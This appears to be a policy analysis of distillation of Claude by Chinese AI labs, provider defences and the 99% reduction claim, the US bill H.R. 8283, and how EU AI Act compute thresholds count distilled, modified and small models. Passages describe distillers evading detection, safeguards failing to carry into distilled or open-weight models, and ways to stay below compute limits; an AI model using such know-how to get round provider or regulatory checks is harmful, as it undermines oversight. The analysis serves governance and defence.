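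Lambert doubts that the campaigns in Anthropic's report had a large effect. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called their impact "very mixed" and DeepSeek's use of Claude quite small. He thinks most distillation is fairly benign, with developers using many tokens from a strong model to clean and refine data they already have. He acknowledged that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

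CNAS takes the opposite view. It argues that even a third of the Claude tokens would exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group, put that data at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, so CNAS overstates the difference. The three companies' shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek's 1% comes to roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens. This is less than R1's fine-tuning data, but still enough to matter if the answers were good.

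Some of the traffic may not have been for training. The three agencies reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. Anthropic has said that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models reached Claude, including one about surveillance footage, a query linked to the Chinese military. If Claude's answers went straight back to Kimi's users, Moonshot was reselling Claude, which is a different breach of the rules from distillation.

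Directly measuring how much distillation helped Chinese models would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' models nor their data, and that such an experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores cannot settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, which is consistent with distillation but could also reflect a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

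CNAS argues instead that distillation must be working, because otherwise these companies would be making a remarkable strategic error. That doesn't follow if distillation costs little, since a company may sensibly do it for a small improvement. IAPS describes the expected cost to the companies as trivial compared with what they gain.

The accusers also have money at stake, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fear that cheaper imitations will take their customers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Osmonbekov linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's planned share sale, because investors will want to know whether Anthropic's lead over Chinese rivals can last. This gives the company reason to publicise theft, but also to avoid exaggerating how easily others can copy its product.

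Anthropic, which has long supported chip controls, also used the allegations to defend them. It argued that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that the controls have failed. It added that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. The arithmetic above only partly supports the second point, because 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could perform 10^23 FLOP in about three days. Chips are a much tighter limit on the earlier training that makes a student model good enough to benefit from distillation, and on the reinforcement learning that follows.

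Several companies observed similar behaviour on separate services, so the claim that large campaigns took place is fairly credible even without published records. The evidence that distillation explains most of the Chinese companies' progress is much weaker.

### Whether the safeguards carry over

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the teacher model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, likewise says that such models learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training, though neither source cites an experiment.

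The claim is plausible. A student trained on a model's refusals would learn to refuse, but developers who want coding skills send coding prompts, and few of the answers will be refusals. The provider's other safeguards, including classifiers and account bans, are separate from the model and cannot pass to the student.

However, the student model's developer can add its own safety training, so a lack of safeguards is partly that developer's choice. DeepSeek allegedly requested answers that would satisfy Chinese censors, which suggests that it paid attention to what its models would say, though its priorities differed from Anthropic's.

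Anthropic also cites GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that Anthropic says learned hacking skills from American models. A US government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. This assessment is evidence that the model is dangerous, but not that distillation removed any safeguard. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards regardless of where its developer got the training data. A convincing test of whether distillation removes safeguards would compare distilled and independently trained models of similar ability, before and after their developers' own safety work.

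### What the companies can tell each other

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation. The Frontier Model Forum is one channel for this, but CNAS noted in June that xAI was not a member.

Sharing information matters because a distiller may reach the same model by several routes. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with the model's developer. Other services forward requests to whichever model is cheapest or best for the task. These requests appear to the developer to come from the forwarding service, and only that service knows which customer sent each one. Many lawful software companies depend on such services, so blocking them all would be very disruptive.

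American law also makes the companies cautious about sharing information. Competition law restricts some kinds of cooperation between rivals, and the Stored Communications Act limits when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange technical signals about distillation if they don't share the messages themselves.

AI companies could share a database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. If two companies recorded matching codes, they would know that similar prompts had reached both of them, without showing each other the prompts. Technology companies already share hashes to find copies of terrorist videos. But distillation prompts vary, and changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash. The database would need a method that gives similar codes to similar texts, which would sometimes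 match ordinary prompts too. The Forum warns in its brief that every distillation method it describes also has benign uses.

The three security agencies also recommended sharing, and told companies to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. This could work against a real campaign, because the distiller might not notice until after training. But a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal, whereas they would notice a refusal.

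### Where the 99 percent figure comes from

In October 2026 news organisations reported that Anthropic had cut distillation by up to 99%, a figure that comes from Anthropic's own statement of 12 October. The number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, a fall of 90 to 99%, according to the statement as quoted in Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

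The measurement concerns transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from users. It does not show how much distillers still learned from Claude's ordinary answers, or how many attempts they made. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the result rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic admits it does not know how long the defences will hold. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the distillers may have moved to other providers. Any such count includes only the extraction Anthropic detects, so it would also fall if distillers concealed their activity better.

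The range is also wide. If distillers had been taking 150 billion tokens, a 90% fall would leave them with 15 billion, more than twice the estimated fine-tuning data for R1, while a 99% fall would leave them with 1.5 billion.

Anthropic restricted how users can move reasoning transcripts between conversations and accounts, trained classifiers to detect attempts to extract them, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifiers could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of every ten million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but legitimate customers may also be charged for requests blocked by mistake. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid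 traffic.

### A federal bill that relies on private terms

Existing law fits distillation poorly. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary outputs. Using false credentials may be a crime, but prosecutors would have to bring cases against people in other countries.

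Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April 2026. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person must also have bypassed the owner's access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such training.

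The government could infer the purpose of the requests from all the circumstances, including their volume and timing, how narrowly they focus on certain abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and whether they coincide with the development of a rival model. This resembles an aggregation rule without a numerical threshold. Officials could judge all the accounts together, so an average of 670 exchanges per account would no longer protect anyone. But they would still depend on AI companies to find and link the accounts.

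Under the bill as introduced, the State Department would lead an assessment of who had carried out distillation attacks and publish their names. A committee of officials would then vote on adding those responsible for later attacks to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The president could also freeze their assets in the United States. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, writes that American AI companies would have to refuse service to organisations on the Entity List. CNAS disagrees, because the Commerce Department does not currently apply its export rules to answers from an online model. The threat to its chip supply may therefore deter a laboratory more than the threat of losing access to Claude.

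The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics mainly object to the bill because federal sanctions would rest partly on private contracts. Terms of service differ between companies and can change often, so a company could change which conduct exposes a foreign organisation to sanctions by rewriting its terms. Critics want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, since the government might otherwise rely too heavily on what AI companies tell it.

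The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not only those in China or Russia. Read literally, this definition covers a French university group that trains a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms. The government would be unlikely to freeze the group's assets, but the group's lawyers might still advise it to abandon the research.

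The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a revised version of the bill to a larger measure. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department but kept the definition of an attack.

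By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three other bills, on chips and chipmaking equipment, for inclusion in the annual defence act, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

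If Congress has not passed a bill by early January, the bill lapses and a sponsor must reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283* counts 19 Republican cosponsors for that bill and only two Democratic ones, although Democrats on the committee also voted for it.

A narrower proposal from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, has a sponsor from each party. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop standards for detecting them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). A common definition would depend less on each company's terms of service, but the standards would be voluntary.

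## What models below the threshold can do, alone and combined

A distilled model can stay below a compute limit partly because the count leaves out its teacher's training. Developers can also get more ability from each FLOP in other ways, mostly through ordinary engineering. How much a compute limit misses depends on how good the models below it have become, how much software and extra computation can improve them, and how long they take to catch up with the leading models.

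### Models under the European limit

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers that many developers publish. In the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, two help to produce a prediction and the other four help to work out how to adjust the parameters. If N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens, the training compute is

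C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's limit of 10^25. DeepSeek could have trained the same model on three times as much text before reaching the limit. If the model had used all its parameters for each token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the limit.

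The formula gives only a rough figure, and V3 is now an old model. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for newer models, along with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Released | Open-weight | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
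| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Yes | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Yes | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

All four open-weight models in the table fall below the European limit. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. Given the wide margins of error, it also scored about the same as Grok 4, whose estimated compute is 86 times higher.

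These figures don't show that compute has stopped mattering. GPT-5 was still slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, which came out more than five months later. Kimi's developers could also use better methods and data than OpenAI had in 2023, and perhaps other companies' models.

It is harder to tell whether the strongest open-weight models of 2026 fall below the threshold, because Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April, or for GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check them.

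Ansari also mentions a proposal to raise the EU limit to 10^26 because the largest training runs have grown quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 would then be the only model in the table to exceed the limit.

### Where the savings come from

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute a developer could save with four techniques and proposes a correction to the limit for each.

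| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Detectable general improvement at about 15% extra compute | Count fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original training |
| Model reuse | Uses a trained model to teach another, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower the limit tenfold for such models |
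| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76% less compute | Lower the EU limit to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Extra computation at time of use | Lets the model reason longer or make many attempts | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Add the equivalent amount of training compute |

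The 15% figure comes from a published scaling law in which a model's test error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in that error at about 1%, so they looked for a 2% improvement to be confident that it was real. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144 times the original compute. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, so the rule would not apply to nearly everyone who adapts a model for a shop or a hospital. But they also cite a method that greatly improved a model's results on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of its original compute, which a 15% threshold would not cover.

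The tenfold saving from model reuse is less certain. Some of the examples behind it compare the sizes of the student and teacher models, not the compute needed to reach equal ability. In the one distillation experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot against training compute, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In reinforcement learning, developers who reused an earlier system needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match it, but only two to five times less to surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of their estimates come from experiments designed to measure something else. There is also no good reason to multiply the savings together, because a model that already imitates a strong teacher may gain less from also being expanded.

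The corrections also require officials to know how a developer made the model. If the EU lowered its limit to 10^24 for reused models, DeepSeek-V3 would be well above it, but the lower limit would apply only if officials could establish that DeepSeek had trained V3 on another model's answers.

Using more computation when a model is run can improve its performance without adding to its training count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP needs around 10^11 operations for each step of an answer. If its operator uses 10^14 per step instead, they expect it to perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

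One way to use the extra computation is to generate many answers and choose the best. This works especially well where a computer can check the answers, for example by running a program or verifying a calculation. Extra computation can therefore replace more training in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times more computation per request replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Generating many drafts of an essay would be less useful, because someone would have to read them.

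Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would use this method to avoid a limit, because it makes every answer more expensive. That is a good argument about a company with millions of users, but someone who needs only a few dozen very good answers could afford to pay a thousand times the usual price for each.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of tests on hacking tasks, suggests how much a higher token limit can improve a model's results. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on half of the tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When the testers reran the tasks it had failed, with a limit of ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Rerunning only the failures also gave the model a second chance, so the higher token limit may not explain the whole increase.

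### Several small models in place of one large one

Training compute also stays the same when a developer gives a model tools or has several copies of it work together. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both on three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the group version, an orchestrator divided each question among three helpers that could search the web, run code or read files. The helpers communicated only with the orchestrator.

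The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. GAIA has questions that require several steps and tools, AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA tests advanced science, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard expert questions.

| System | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-billion model, no tools or reasoning | 4.8 | 18.3 | 44.9 | 3.0 |
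| One 8-billion model with tools and reasoning | 21.8 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 3.0 |
| Group of 8-billion models, reasoning orchestrator | 23.0 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 4.0 |
| One 32-billion model with tools and reasoning | 23.0 | 45.0 | 60.1 | 6.5 |

With no further training, the 8-billion-parameter model's GAIA score rose from 4.8 to 23.0, matching that of a model four times its size. Most of this gain came from tools and reasoning. Dividing the work added only 1.2 points on GAIA, but more in mathematics and science. The group's ten-point lead over the 32-billion-parameter model in mathematics may be fragile, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 60 problems, where ten points would be six problems.

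An aggregation rule would not help much here. The group consisted of copies of one model, so a regulator who added up the group's training compute would count that model only once. Adding up the computation each copy performs while running would also fail because, like counting a customer's requests, it would mostly measure how much the system was used.

The number of agents is also a poor trigger for regulation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested a single agent that carried out, in turn, all the roles in procedures designed for several agents. When those procedures used the same model for every role, the single agent matched or slightly outperformed the group, usually at a lower cost. If a law covered systems with more than ten agents, a developer could often avoid it by running the same procedure with one.

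Groups of small models still have clear limits. No system that Żywot and colleagues tested scored above 6.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. The orchestrator, which plans the work, also mattered far more than its helpers. With a reasoning orchestrator of 8 billion parameters, the system scored 23.0 on GAIA when its helpers had 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 when they had 32 billion. Someone who wants a stronger group therefore needs a better orchestrator, which is the part most likely to require a large model.

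Other comparisons from 2026 had similar results. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a group of agents that operate Android phone apps, all initially running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then switched every agent except the planner to a model with 8 billion parameters. The success rate barely changed, although the margin of error would allow for a fall of about six points. They concluded that, for these tasks, the planner was the agent that needed a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available.

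*Delegent* (2026) also left a frontier model in charge, which handed narrower jobs, such as running tests and searching documents, to a model with 27 billion parameters. Spending on the frontier model fell by 67% for long coding tasks and by 59% for searches, with no loss in performance. Even a model with 2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, cut the coding cost by 66%. These savings are consistent with an estimate by Belcak and colleagues, cited in *Exstill* (2026), that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the requests that three agent programs send to large ones.

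None of these studies compared a group of only small models with a single frontier model. They show that small models can do much of a frontier model's routine work, but not that they can replace it. Ball and Ramakrishnan wondered whether hundreds of small models could match one very large model, and that question remains open.

Mixing a frontier model with small models still matters for use-based rules, because the frontier model's provider can see the plan but not the work a small model does on the user's own computer.

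### Harm that needs little computation

Some harmful projects may not need a frontier model even for planning. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that rules aimed at large models leave serious gaps for small ones. Puri took test scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face ranking and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For any given date, he took the models above a certain average score and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. By this measure, the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

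That figure is already dated. The paper appeared in January 2026, but Puri consulted many of its sources in May 2025, and the best model in the ranking had an average score of only 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have tuned their models to these well-known tests. The general direction is probably right, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip performed as well as the best models from a year earlier or less.

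Puri then estimated the computation needed for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, the mass production of fake nude images, and telephone fraud with a cloned voice. He assumed the campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He estimated that ten Nvidia V100 chips, introduced in 2017, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns and would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

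For the two text campaigns, Puri's assumptions imply totals between about 10^15 and 10^18 operations. The larger figure is one ten-millionth of the EU limit of 10^25, which applies only to training compute. The models used would usually fall below that limit too. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and reaching 10^25 would require more than 55 trillion tokens.

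Harmful and lawful uses overlap in how much computation they need, so if lawmakers lowered the limit to cover such campaigns, it would cover some work by biologists and advertisers first. Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reported that every ordinary use needed more computation than any of the campaigns. His figures don't fully support that, because he puts a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre at 10^13 to 10^14 operations, which is less than either text campaign would need on his assumptions. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18 operations, and training a system to recommend advertisements took 10^18 to 10^19.

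These were simulations, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. The email simulation also assumed that the attacker already had access to company accounts. Gaining that access, and moving the stolen money afterwards, may be much harder than writing the messages. The original email fraud and the Brexit accounts both predate modern language models, so the models may make such campaigns cheaper without being necessary for them. If so, account security and checks on bank transfers would do more good than any limit on models.

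The evidence is stronger that size matters little for some single tasks. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) give two military examples. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software that finds radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

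Gupta and Reddie conclude that officials have mistaken a convenient measure for the danger itself. They would define AI weaponisation by a person's intention to cause harm or by a system's immediate ability to do so, whatever the system's size. That definition would cover a small targeting system, but someone would have to test the system on the relevant task, and a government may not know it exists. Their examples are specialised tools, whereas compute limits such as the EU's concern general-purpose models. A model that recognises warships is dangerous in one predictable way, while a much larger general model might help with hundreds of projects that nobody has thought to test for.

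### A lead of several months

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos still consider a threshold useful for selecting models for closer examination, and Ansari calls it necessary but not sufficient. A threshold can miss many harmful uses of small models and still be a worthwhile first filter if the most dangerous new abilities appear first in the largest models and smaller models take some time to catch up.

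The usual measure of that delay compares open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap at three months, or about 7 points on its index. By May 2026 the gap was four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The delay seems to be longer in hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

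The strongest open-weight model in AISI's tests was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The networks had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

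It is too early to say that the gap in hacking is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Moonshot's new model significantly below the most recent leaders. The largest jumps AISI had seen in hacking ability also came from closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026. AISI does not claim to know how soon open-weight models will match them.

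An open-weight model isn't necessarily below the threshold. GLM-5.2 may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, in which case the EU's presumption would apply to it. Among models that Epoch AI estimates are below the threshold, the best comparison is Kimi K2.5, which was still slightly behind GPT-5 more than five months after GPT-5's release. One comparison can't establish an average, but it suggests that models below the threshold are months rather than years behind the frontier.

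A delay of that length gives governments and companies some warning. If officials learn from tests that a frontier model can find a new kind of software flaw, they have perhaps half a year before a model that anyone can download can do the same. Software companies can fix a great deal in that time. Legislators usually need longer, and even the US export authorities, who could act by letter, took about 17 months to require a licence for Nvidia's H20.

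Being behind the frontier also doesn't make a model harmless. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025, before it had released Opus 4.5. Nine months later GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks, and a user could run it without any provider watching. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

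A lower limit would catch some of these models sooner. At 10^24 FLOP, the EU presumption would cover all four open-weight models in Epoch AI's table. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models that large at the end of 2024, a manageable number, though it has surely grown. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the rate Seferis and Fist cite, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in the limit in about two years.

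## How the EU AI Act counts the compute behind small and modified models

A government worried about capable models below a compute limit can lower the limit or count more of the computation behind each model. The European Union has kept its limit and tried to count more computation. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to *cumulative* training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the Commission thinks that total should include.

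The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Models on either side of the limit

The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before its main training run starts. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. A company with a lower estimate must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, because later training may take it over the threshold.

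A company that contests the presumption has to supply the evidence, and the Commission won't exempt a model for having good safeguards. The Commission also treats "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a small model can match last year's best model without having high-impact capabilities.

If a model below the compute limit has high-impact capabilities, its developer in principle has the same duties as the developer of a model above it. But only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, and the Commission's guidelines leave the methods for measuring capabilities to later legislation.

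The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria it must consider, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission's advice on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that gains much of its ability from tools, even though a compute count doesn't measure that ability. But the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and people may have been using the model for months by then.

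### What goes into the total

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It also gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that the public can't get | Yes, including data the developer discards |
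| Generating training data that anyone can get | No |
| Training the parameters of an earlier model that the new one builds on | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's attempts | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff better methods | No |

If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private answers (synthetic data) and trains its own model on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. If the answers are publicly accessible, it counts none of that computation, because the developer may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public material. Two companies could therefore train identical models on the same answers and report different totals.

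The entry on earlier parameters can add together the compute of separately trained models. For example, if a developer merges the parameters of two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The guidelines provide no way to add up the compute if the developer instead keeps the models separate and has them work together through software. The total also excludes the computation a model uses to answer customers, since the Act refers to methods that improve a model before deployment.

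Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report a total of 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is slightly above the limit.

### The compute of a teacher model

The guidelines explicitly allow developers to leave out the compute used to train a student model's teacher, which they call a parent model, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Some legal commentary gives the impression that a student inherits its teacher's compute. Technology's Legal Edge, for example, says that smaller or more efficient variants of a large model still count as general-purpose models if the large model met the test.

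Technology's Legal Edge may still be right about a company that distils its own model, but for a different reason. The Commission treats whatever a provider does after the large initial training run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A student model distilled from the provider's own systemic-risk model would then legally be the same model, so the duties would cover it without any new calculation.

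These two passages aren't fully consistent. The company might train the student on a large body of ordinary text before the distillation, then argue that this run was the start of a new model, for which it need not count the teacher's training. The Commission's broad idea of a model supports the opposite conclusion, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

The text is clearer when the teacher belongs to another company. The shared lifecycle covers only work done by or for the teacher's own provider, so the student has its own compute total. That total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's private answers, even if they were generated on another company's servers. It excludes the far larger amount used to train the teacher. If one of the Chinese companies accused of distilling Claude offered its model in Europe, it could exclude the compute used to train Claude.

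This exclusion makes sense because a customer seldom knows how much compute went into a commercial model. Counting that compute in full would also put a university group's tiny model above the limit if the group trained it on a few thousand answers from a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a tenfold lower limit for reused models, which would avoid both problems. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as the technology evolves.

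### Modifications above and below a third

The AI Act defines a model's provider as the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Many companies adapt other providers' models, and the Commission didn't want all of them to become providers. A company that modifies a model therefore becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

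The Commission uses compute as an indication of such a change. The modification must take more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The limit is a fraction because training a large model on the same extra text takes more compute than training a small one. The Commission expected that few modifications would initially exceed the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos would set it at 15%. By the scaling law they use, a third more compute lowers a model's test error by about 4%, twice the improvement they look for.

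If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, the limit depends on whether that model poses systemic risk. If it does, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the level above which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose. Both limits are usually much lower than a third of the original model's true compute, so modifiers have a reason to find out the true figure.

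A company's duties after passing the limit depend on the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes only a light duty, documenting the changes and the new training data. But under the guidelines, if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too. The company then takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

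### Three worked examples

The models in these examples are hypothetical.

| Case | Compute counted (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student distilled from another company's model | 3.9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No presumption of systemic risk |
| One company adds 9.5 × 10^24 to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 10^25, a third of the original | The modifier probably isn't a provider |
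| Three companies in turn each add 1.9 × 10^24 to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 each, 1.17 × 10^25 in total | 2 × 10^24 each, 10^25 in total | No company passes a third, but the final model's status is unclear |

The distilled model, or student, has 40 billion parameters. Its developer first trains it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains it on 400 billion tokens of private answers from the teacher, which adds about 10^23 FLOP. Generating those answers takes roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, because the teacher uses 200 billion parameters at a time and generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

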